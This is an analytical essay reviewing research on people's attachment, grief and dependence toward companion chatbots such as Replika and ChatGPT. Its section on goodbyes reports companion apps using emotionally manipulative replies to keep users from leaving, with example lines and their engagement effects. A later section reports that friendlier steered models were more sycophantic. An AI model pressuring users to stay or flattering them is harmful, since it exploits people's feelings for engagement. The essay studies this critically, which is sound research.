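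It is less clear that users perceive the relationship as reciprocal. Manoli and colleagues interviewed people who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it was a person, a combination the researchers call "bounded personhood". A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika, with a virtual child on the way, but was "not ready" to believe that it truly thinks or feels. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but hesitated to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it". In the survey, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 out of 10 on average but their respect for it at only 1.4, a gap that would be unusual toward a human partner.

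Many interviewees said that the conversations felt real while they were happening, but that the feeling faded when they stopped to think. In some optical illusions, two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and found that they match. If perceived reciprocity works similarly, users can experience an illusion without holding a false belief, and a warning label would tell many of them only what they already know. Raveendhran and Foulk's results complicate the argument further. If people feel better partly because they expect a machine not to judge them, some of the comfort depends on seeing the chatbot as less than a person.

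The argument also depends on what reciprocity requires, and one possible requirement is inner feeling. Comfort doesn't seem to require the giver to feel anything, since a nurse at the end of a double shift may properly comfort a patient with kind words while feeling only tired. Friendship does seem to require feeling. Someone who learned that a close friend had felt nothing through years of kind messages would probably think the friendship a sham.

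Perhaps care counts because the giver sacrifices something. A friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning shows that you matter more to them than sleep. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested part of this idea in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Across four studies, people repeatedly chose between a caring reply from a human and one from ChatGPT, knowing which was which. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as better and, in every study, as more effortful. People tended to feel more heard when they saw more effort in a reply.

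Recipients therefore seem to care how much effort goes into a reply, but they apparently judge that effort from the text, which makes it easy to misjudge. They may also have answered the question about effort as if the AI were a person. The human replies used for comparison were not always strong, either. In the first two studies, they came from five undergraduates who had each written 40 of them. The AI's lead on feeling heard fell from 0.84 points on a seven-point scale in the second study to 0.21 in the third, which used human replies chosen for their quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders.

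The least demanding standard for reciprocity is reliable response. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, counts something as reciprocal if it can respond contingently to a person, meaning its behaviour depends on what the person does. Chatbots and pets easily meet this standard, but so does a thermostat, more or less, which suggests that the standard is too weak to describe a friendship. A friend can also notice a need that nobody has mentioned, and can say no. The illusion argument is therefore strongest against someone who takes a chatbot for a friend, and has little force against someone who says only that talking to it helps.

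### Two identical message histories

Suppose two people have each exchanged the same messages over a year. A friend wrote the replies to one and a model wrote the replies to the other, but both people believe they were writing to a friend. They have presumably had the same comfort, since they read the same replies. If comfort were all that mattered, the person with the model would lose nothing by learning the truth.

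Most people would probably feel that they had lost something if a friend's replies came from a model instead, even if the words were the same. The friend gave up time to write, would notice if the messages stopped, and might turn up at the door. A company can replace a model overnight, and some users have grieved when this happened. The messages themselves don't show these differences. Defenders of chatbots can fairly reply that many people have no such friend to write to at three in the morning, so their choice may be between the model's messages and none.

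Researchers have run short versions of this comparison by switching the labels on replies. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply from either Bing Chat or another person. They labelled each reply as coming from an AI or a human, regardless of who had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard, which the researchers define as feeling understood, validated and valued. Believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard, though this effect was smaller among people who felt positively about AI. The two effects were about the same size and roughly cancelled out, as Wakslak explains in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*.

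Outside raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while the human writers, who had no training, gave more practical suggestions. The AI's advantage may have come from making fewer of these suggestions. The researchers didn't vary mirroring, so its contribution remains unknown.

Later experiments have confirmed that the label matters. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people, who rated identical AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Mirroring is a way of appearing to share a feeling, so it may lose more of its effect than other kinds of support when people know a machine produced it.

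Labeling a conversation partner as an AI does not remove the effect of the words. When Kleinert and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI, closeness still rose by about 1.0 point during the conversation, compared with 1.2 points for those who thought their partner was human. With the AI label, the rise was almost identical whether the answers came from the model or from real students. Some of the rise may come simply from answering personal questions for 15 minutes, which the study cannot rule out because every participant had a partner.

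Low expectations can help a chatbot. In the other three studies by Raveendhran and Foulk, people expected little empathy from AI, and its support exceeded their expectations by more than human support did. This led them to judge it more effective. The finding is consistent with the label penalty if people hold AI and humans to different standards. They may find a machine's sympathy less convincing than a person's and still be pleasantly surprised by it.

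### The urge to look after a chatbot

Mutual care also involves giving, and some users feel they owe their chatbot something. A Replika user who spoke to Manoli and colleagues regularly backs up her chatbot's chats. She regards this as an obligation, because she has a body and can do things in the world that the chatbot can't. Twelve of the 30 interviewees believed their conversations helped the chatbot learn and develop.

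De Freitas explains such behaviour using attachment theory, which holds that people have separate motivational systems for seeking and giving comfort. Fans may be devoted to a celebrity who doesn't ask them individually for help, and a pet that needs care can't talk through its owner's problems. A companion chatbot can offer comfort and also claim to be lonely, so a user who leaves may feel they are both losing support and abandoning someone in need. De Freitas suggests that this could draw care away from other people. He predicts that feelings of responsibility for a chatbot will help explain why some users replace human company with it, and that needy messages will hold people longer the more attached they are. Neither prediction has been tested directly yet.

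### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas's main evidence is an earlier study of how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps and classified the replies. They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, and left it out of their 37.4% average.

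GPT-4o played the user and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although they are called "real farewells" in the abstract. Each goodbye followed only four exchanges, so the apps had little time to adapt to the user. Many people also leave without saying goodbye. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% included one.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

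| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Reply in the experiment | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting at something to come | 16% | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user | 13% | "No, you're not going", with a grab at the arm | 63 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds |
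| Suggesting it is too soon to go | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds |
| Pleading neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds |
| Plain farewell | – | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds |

In the audit, another 3% of the manipulative replies simply ignored the goodbye.

These tactics differ from mirroring. Someone who writes "I'm going to head off now" has expressed no distress, so a chatbot that begs them to stay is introducing a new emotion. A mirrored reply would be another calm goodbye, much like the one the control group received. The experiment therefore tested pressure at the moment of leaving and provides little evidence about the effects of mirroring during a conversation.

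The researchers report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because the control group sent only 0.23 messages on average after the farewell, compared with 3.60 in the group that received the hint. Much of the extra conversation was people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters the participant repeated that they were going.

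The results give the caregiving account only weak support. Pleading, which appeals most directly to a wish to look after someone, kept people for the shortest time. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after all five tactics. Still, more than half of those who answered the pleading did so politely, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Fifteen minutes of conversation may also be too short for guilt to develop. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but they didn't repeat the comparison with pleading.

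They also showed each of 1,137 people one of these goodbyes from a fictional app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, intention to quit averaged 70 after the pleading, 46 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the hint. The last two did not differ significantly. A company trying to prolong conversations would therefore have little reason to make its chatbot plead, since a hint keeps people in the conversation more than twice as long than pleading does and puts few of them off.

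## What counts as attachment to a chatbot

Psychologists have fairly strict criteria for attachment, and they disagree about whether anyone has yet shown that chatbot users meet them. Staying a minute longer because a chatbot hints at one more thing to say is not enough to show attachment, since the user may only be curious.

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why young children stay close to particular adults. He thought the tendency had evolved because it kept children safe. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth studied it by watching one-year-olds in an unfamiliar room with toys while their mothers went out and came back. Many of the children explored the toys while their mother was there, became upset when she left and went to her for comfort when she returned. Psychologists now look for four signs of attachment, in adults as well as children:

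- Seeking closeness: the person tries to stay near the other, or in touch.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the other for comfort when frightened or upset.
- Secure base: the person draws enough confidence from the other to take on difficult things elsewhere.
- Separation distress: the person suffers when the other is lost or out of reach.

The secure base is easy to overlook because the evidence for it is found outside the relationship. If the student who failed her chemistry exam feels better after talking to her chatbot, she has used it as a safe haven. If the conversation also gives her the courage to see her teacher, she has used it as a secure base too.

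Ainsworth also held that nobody else can simply take an attachment figure's place. For example, a kind stranger does not make up for an absent mother. By the same reasoning, a user who would be just as happy with any other pleasant chatbot is not attached to the one they use.

Attachment doesn't require the other party to feel anything. Psychologists have applied attachment theory to pets, favourite possessions and religious figures (Shu, Lai and He, 2026). *Human-AI attachment*, which reviews this work, defines attachment to AI as a "one-way, non-reciprocal emotional bond" that people form through direct interaction. A user can therefore be attached to a chatbot even if they are mistaken about whether it cares.

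### Parasocial bonds, habit, dependence and addiction

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the one-sided ties that audiences form with radio and television performers, which they called parasocial. A viewer may feel that she knows a newsreader who has never heard of her. A chatbot, unlike a newsreader, can ask her how her exam went. Shu and colleagues treat attachment to AI as a special kind of parasocial bond, in which the other side answers. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, think these answers change the relationship too much for a purely one-sided model to fit.

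A habit can form without an emotional bond. People repeat many things because the time or place prompts them to, and they may miss the routine more than the particular activity. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which users' ties to chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot to manage feelings, when that reliance is hard to reduce or displaces other support. It can accompany attachment, but a person can be deeply attached to a chatbot and still ring a friend in a crisis. For this reason, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who wrote the caregiving account of companion apps, separates secure from dysfunctional attachment. He told Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" because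 a sense of security can make people more resilient.

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, explains that the usual signs of behavioural addiction are losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or carrying on despite real harm. Heavy use or strong feeling is not enough, and neither is turning to a chatbot for reassurance. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, an October 2026 paper on AI companions, also warns against treating intensive use as disordered in itself.

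### Three users

Examples make the differences easier to see. One man talks to a chatbot every night but doesn't mind when the service is down. A woman grieves after an update changes her companion's personality. Another man wants to stop using his chatbot but can't.

| Criterion | Nightly user who shrugs | User who grieves | User who can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Yes, though perhaps from routine | Yes, if she tries to get the old version back | Yes, against his own wishes |
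| Safe haven | Unknown until he has a bad day | Likely, if she used to go to it when upset | Possible, but he may go when bored |
| Secure base | No sign of it | Unknown, since grief is no evidence either way | Doubtful, if the chatbot keeps him from other things |
| Separation distress | None during a short outage | Yes | Yes, though it may be craving |
| Best description | Habit or casual company | Attachment, if the first three hold | Addiction, with or without attachment |

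The nightly user shows why hours of use are a poor measure of attachment. Similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. His shrug isn't conclusive either, since most people can spend an evening apart from a spouse without distress. Ainsworth found that some infants hardly reacted when their mothers left, and she classed them as attached but avoidant. Better evidence would be whom he would turn to if his father went into hospital, and how he would feel if the company permanently deleted his chatbot.

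The grieving user comes closest to attachment, but people also grieve for a cancelled television series or a house they have sold. If the updated chatbot is just as kind and she still wants the old one, she regards the old one as irreplaceable. Whether the old chatbot was ever a secure base depends on whether, before the update, she had started going out more because she could talk it over afterwards, or had stopped going out.

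Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on users who can't stop, in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Some posters said the chatbot dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities, and some had tried to quit and failed. The "genie" in the title refers to the chatbot's capacity to give people exactly what they want with almost no effort.

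Shen and colleagues sort people who post about their own chatbot addiction into three types: escapist roleplays, pseudosocial companions and epistemic rabbit holes. Only the second looks much like attachment. Someone who invents a new character for every roleplay has no particular character to be attached to, and someone who can't stop asking questions may not care where the answers come from. So a person can apparently be addicted to chatbots without being attached to one. But these users judged for themselves that they had a problem, and their posts can't establish how common it is or whether a clinician would agree.

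### Whether users meet the criteria

De Freitas argues that users show all four signs of attachment. Part of his evidence, described in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, is a study of 14 Replika users in which people fitted the chatbot into daily routines, talking to it at lunch or before bed. That is a form of seeking closeness, but someone who is indifferent to a chatbot can also talk to it every night.

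Attachment also includes how close users say they feel to the chatbot. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 people recruited through Replika forums on Reddit. Their average age was about 31, and 23% were women. Each participant rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand and their Replika, on measures such as how satisfied they were and how far they could count on it "when things go wrong". Users reported feeling closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. Only a family member ranked higher, according to HBS AI Institute, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant placed it below their human relationships.

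These ratings show strong feeling among committed users, but closeness is not one of the four criteria. Being able to count on someone is more like a safe haven, though people can also count on someone they aren't attached to. The 14 users with routines and the 101 with high ratings are different groups, so the findings don't show that anyone meets all four criteria.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan describes in detail, is more sceptical. Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues examined 12 original studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, two of them preprints. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

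The reviewers argue that researchers lack evidence that matches their labels, often blur distinct concepts and group very different technologies together. Impram told Dolan that the team wanted to see "what researchers had actually measured" before drawing conclusions from words like attachment and addiction. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported may be a sign of a safe haven, but it does not establish that the students drew confidence from Replika in the rest of their lives, would suffer without it or had lost control of their use.

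Research on robots has long faced this complaint. Mitchell and Jeon's *Exploring Emotional Connections* reviews the literature on attachment to robots. Dolan reports a similar criticism, from a review of 30 such studies, that work on emotional bonds with robots seldom draws on established attachment theories.

The critical review also has weaknesses. The team's original search records did not survive, so they checked each source against published records. They dropped two, added one they had overlooked, and describe the final set as non-exhaustive. The search stopped at 2025, and some of the studies concern robots that work nothing like a modern chatbot. A lack of proof in 12 studies also doesn't show that users aren't attached. The woman who grieves might meet every criterion, but a researcher who asked her only about loneliness and support would not learn that.

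### What the scales ask

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to measure attachment to AI. A useful questionnaire should distinguish people who are attached to a chatbot from those who are enthusiastic about it. *My Boyfriend is AI*, an analysis of a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, found that pictures of couples were among the main subjects of the community's most viewed posts. A member who enjoys making these pictures might talk to the chatbot for hours, trust it, feel close to it and recommend it to everyone without being attached to it.

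Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University based their scale on questionnaires about adult relationships. The scale measures attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance towards AI (Waseda University, *Attachment Theory*, 2025). In human relationships, anxiety is roughly worry about rejection, and avoidance is discomfort with closeness. People who score low on both count as securely attached. That works for couples, because researchers can usually assume there is a bond. But a person who hardly thinks about a chatbot won't worry about being rejected by it, so a low anxiety score could reflect security or indifference.

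Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* reports that nearly three-quarters of the 265 participants in Yang and Oshio's main study sought advice from AI, and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence. Someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets might agree with both statements, as the enthusiast would.

Chen and colleagues describe a scale by Hu and colleagues that fits the theory better because it covers all four criteria. It still relies on self-reports. A user may sincerely say that a chatbot gives her confidence, but a secure base should also change what she does when she isn't talking to it. Diaries could help check such reports, for example by recording whether she takes on more difficult things in the weeks when she uses the chatbot, and whether she turns to it more on bad days than on good ones.

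Chen and colleagues began with interviews of 52 Chinese users who already used AI for more than practical help. Most were young women, and 35 of the 52 described the relationship as romantic. In 33 interviews, people described bad reactions to losing access or to the AI losing its memory, and in 20 they described confiding in it when distressed. The interviewers asked participants how they would feel if the AI's entire chat history disappeared and it no longer remembered them. Asking people to imagine such a loss may bring out more distress than an ordinary outage would.

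The team turned the interviews into a questionnaire and tested it on 673 users. They used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The final 20 questions fell into four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Attachment criterion it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | Experiencing the AI's care as genuine | None directly |
| Separation anxiety | Distress at losing the AI or access to it | Separation distress |
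| Emotional investment | Emotional involvement with the AI | Perhaps seeking closeness |
| Romantic intimacy | Romantic or private interaction | None directly |

Factor analysis can show only that a set of answers belongs together, not that the set should be called attachment. Chen and colleagues say they are measuring "affective bonding", a broader idea than attachment. The enthusiast could score high on romance and investment, and only the questions about separation seem likely to distinguish her from someone who is attached. None of the four sets of answers corresponds to a secure base.

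Questionnaires on dependence and addiction have a similar problem. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found researchers using "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably. Researchers in one 2025 study said that AI dependency was coming to count as a form of behavioural addiction, while those in another from the same year said that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A third study was supposedly about reliance but concerned emotional bonds.

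Many AI dependence scales borrow questions on craving, withdrawal and tolerance from scales for internet or smartphone addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that such questions can confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer whose assistant fails the night before a deadline will be very upset without missing its company. The review also notes that other AI dependence scales contain questions about attachment but none about dependence.

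Measures of attachment and dependence can be correlated partly because their questions overlap. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who thought more highly of the relationship also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Being upset at the thought of losing Replika could count as separation distress on an attachment scale and as withdrawal on a dependence scale. If the questions overlap in this way, people who score high on one scale will tend to score high on the other, whether or not the bond harms them.

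### Grief after a companion changes

Users' reactions to a real loss are better evidence of attachment than their answers to questions about an imaginary one. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Replikas that had responded sexually to sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues report that users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and that Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

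Some of this was surely the anger of customers who had paid for a feature and lost it. De Freitas and colleagues propose that users also felt their companion had become someone else, which they call identity discontinuity. In a separate study, users expected to mourn the loss of their AI companion more than that of any other technology. The comparison is useful because people can be very enthusiastic about cars and apps too. But it rests on expectations, and people often misjudge how a loss will affect them.

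Boles describes a larger study that De Freitas and his team published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. The team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates: the change to Replika, and OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion and looked for explicit mentions of loss and mental health.

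| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss also rose in both communities. Given the timing, the updates probably caused this, especially at Replika, where the update came without warning. The rise was larger at Replika, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But many people on the ChatGPT forums presumably never used it for company, and their posts would lower the average level of grief there, even if those who did use it for company were grieving.

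The percentages count posts, so they can't show how many people grieved. One distressed user may post twenty times while contented users write nothing. The mental health figures apply only to posts that already expressed loss, and they count words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which people also use loosely. The 2024 paper concluded that the Replika update led to "deteriorated mental health". Posts alone can't establish that, and De Freitas acknowledges that the newer study has no clinical assessments. He also notes that Reddit users may use the app unusually heavily and perhaps have fewer friends offline.

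Neither update changed mirroring alone. Replika's came closer, since the chatbot stopped returning one kind of feeling, but the update also removed a paid feature, and the chatbot rebuffed people in the middle of intimate conversations. The GPT-5 update changed warmth, agreement and the underlying model at the same time.

Other researchers have interpreted the same events as closer to addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger over Replika to withdrawal, but allows that this may not be a diagnosable condition. If users crave erotic roleplay, another app that offers it should satisfy them, whereas if they have lost an attachment figure, they should want that particular companion back.

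How people cope with losing a companion chatbot provides some evidence of attachment. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) describes users who export their old conversations, note down the companion's personality traits and write prompts to recreate it on another platform. Other users avoid chatbots altogether after a loss, which is hard to explain as a craving for chatbots in general. Still, someone who had spent months perfecting a character might work just as hard to rebuild it without being attached to it.

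Alcívar Ponce and colleagues systematically reviewed research on how people respond when a companion changes or disappears. They narrowed 1,450 records to 14 studies, half of them purely qualitative, such as interviews or close readings of posts. People described separation distress, symptoms of depression and isolation, and often spoke of the change as a death. Some faced what psychologists call ambiguous loss, because the app still opened and the companion kept its name but no longer seemed like the same character. The researchers also suggest that grief may be lonelier when other people don't think a chatbot is worth grieving for.

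The reviewers rated 13 of the 14 studies as high in quality, but this means only that each was well done for its type of study. Even careful interviews can't measure how common grief is. They also looked only for free-to-read studies of dependence or grief, so people who weren't upset by an update were unlikely to appear. The reviewers therefore conclude cautiously that losing a companion "may be linked" to distress that people describe much as they would a breakup. None of the 14 studies was a randomised trial, so better evidence on cause has to come from experiments such as the one by Kirk and colleagues, who assigned people to chatbots that were more or less relationship-seeking and then measured separation distress.

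## Whether warmer chatbots cause attachment and dependence

People become more attached to a chatbot that acts as if it wants a relationship than to one that acts detached. Kirk and colleagues showed this by randomly assigning people to chatbots. The effects were modest, and the evidence that they amount to emotional dependence is weaker than the evidence for attachment. The researchers also changed several behaviours at once, so their results can't show how much mirroring contributes.

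### A month with a friendlier or colder chatbot

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,820 completed it. They talked to Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined how strongly the model sought a relationship, whether the conversations were about the participant's emotional life or UK policy, and whether the model received notes on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

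Relationship-seeking behaviour here meant humour, claims to have feelings and life experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. The researchers controlled its strength with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the software adds to the activations at one layer:

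new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each with a friendly reply and a distant reply to the same message. They adjusted v until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. At λ = 0, the model behaves normally. Each participant talked to a model with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

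Steering the model was more complicated than giving it a written instruction to be friendly, but it was harder for users to undo. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, models following instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", the trial's measure of separation distress. On a 100-point scale, people with the two relationship-seeking settings scored an average of 6.04 points higher than people with the two relationship-avoiding settings. They also rated the chatbot 10.34 points higher for making them feel understood and 14.48 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Feeling understood is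 a large part of perceived reciprocity, so a friendly manner can apparently create some of the sense of mutual care.

The effect on reliance was smaller, at 2.71 points, and only just statistically significant. To measure reliance, the researchers asked participants whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who agreed may simply have found the chatbot useful. The researchers also fixed the number of sessions and their approximate length, so participants had little opportunity to overuse the chatbot. The trial is therefore much more informative about attachment than about emotional dependence.

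In these comparisons, the researchers tested a friendly chatbot against one they had deliberately made cold, so some of the difference may come from coldness putting people off. Few companies sell a chatbot that cold. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the chatbot's shows of feeling may have seemed excessive or false. Making a typical chatbot somewhat friendlier would probably increase attachment, but by less than the headline figures.

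### What people talked about, and what the chatbot remembered

For some outcomes, the topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. The table gives both effects in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than avoiding | Emotional topics rather than political ones |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
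| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |

The effect of emotional topics on reliance also grew, from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. Part of this may come from the wording of the questions. Someone who has spent the week discussing a divorce with a chatbot has more reason to want to discuss "problems or decisions" with it than someone who has been discussing rail nationalisation. Still, the result suggests that making a chatbot less friendly would not remove all the reliance that comes from confiding in it.

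Memory mostly made no difference to attachment, although participants rated chatbots with notes 2.98 points closer to "friend". They did notice the memory, rating it at 83.6 out of 100 when the chatbot had notes and 33.0 when it did not. Even without notes, relationship-seeking chatbots seemed 13.2 points more personalised. If a chatbot consoles a student who gave up a trip to Greece to revise, its tone may therefore increase her attachment more than its mention of Greece. A history going back years may matter more than these notes, which covered four weeks of short conversations.

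At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye. 44% accepted, although it took extra time for no extra pay. They had much higher separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 compared with 35.9), which suggests that the Friday question measured something real. However, the number of people who said goodbye didn't differ significantly between friendly and cold chatbots. A good number of people said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, and 15.8% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

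The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study, so this difference could partly reflect who took part. But relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on farewells after one session, while after a month farewells varied with its strength, which fits the idea that attachment takes time to form.

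### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues suspected that friendly chatbots might cause a mild version of this mismatch. They measured liking with ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting with separation distress.

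In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Meanwhile, people's separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all the chatbots, and somewhat faster for the more relationship-seeking ones.

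The researchers interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking. But enjoyment fell by only about three points over the month, and distress rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness at a final parting isn't quite the same as craving. Enjoyment can also fade in a good friendship while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that people's sense of being understood also fell by 1.70 points a week, which would be a bad sign in a friendship.

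Participants' intentions are probably better evidence of wanting. Those who spent a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start. A single session had no such effect a month later. The question was about AI companionship in general, so people may have wanted more of it without missing the particular chatbot they used.

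The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% whose wanting rose as their liking fell as showing signs of dependency formation. To express how much the chatbot's manner contributed, they used the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

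number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in exposed group − risk in comparison group)

The number needed to harm was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots, so giving 100 people a friendly chatbot rather than a cold one would lead about 4.3 more of them to show the pattern counted as a sign of dependency. The number was also 23 for emotional topics. For people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with those who discussed government policy with a cold one, it was 11, or about 9.1 more people in every 100. The reported odds ratio for that comparison, 1.70, implies that roughly 27% of the first group showed the pattern, but so did roughly 18% of the second.

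That is one reason not to read the 23% as a rate of disorder. The sorting used only the direction of each person's change, so someone whose enjoyment fell by one point while their sadness rose by one would count, even if they had not lost sleep, neglected anyone or tried to stop. Some people would also fall into this group by chance. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both. The actual figure was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative than the 23%, because chance classifications should affect both groups about equally.

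Worrying patterns in companion chatbot use should not be equated with harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 real-life conversations between 110 adults and Character.AI or Replika, excluding pure roleplay. They looked for behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement. At least one appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but observable harm appeared in only 10.5%. The harm figure may be too low, because transcripts show only the harms that users mention to the chatbot.

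### How much of the effect could be mirroring

Unlike the cold Llama, the friendly one made jokes, described its feelings, talked about its life and took an interest in the user. It was probably also more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues ran a standard sycophancy test, the score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, settings slightly more extreme than those in the trial. Some participants may therefore have felt understood because the chatbot agreed with them.

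The friendly chatbot presumably also mirrored emotions more often, at least when people described something upsetting. But the researchers didn't measure mirroring or vary it separately, so mirroring could account for much of the extra attachment or almost none. To isolate mirroring, an experiment would have to keep the jokes, personal questions and agreement constant, and change only whether the chatbot expressed the same emotion as the user.

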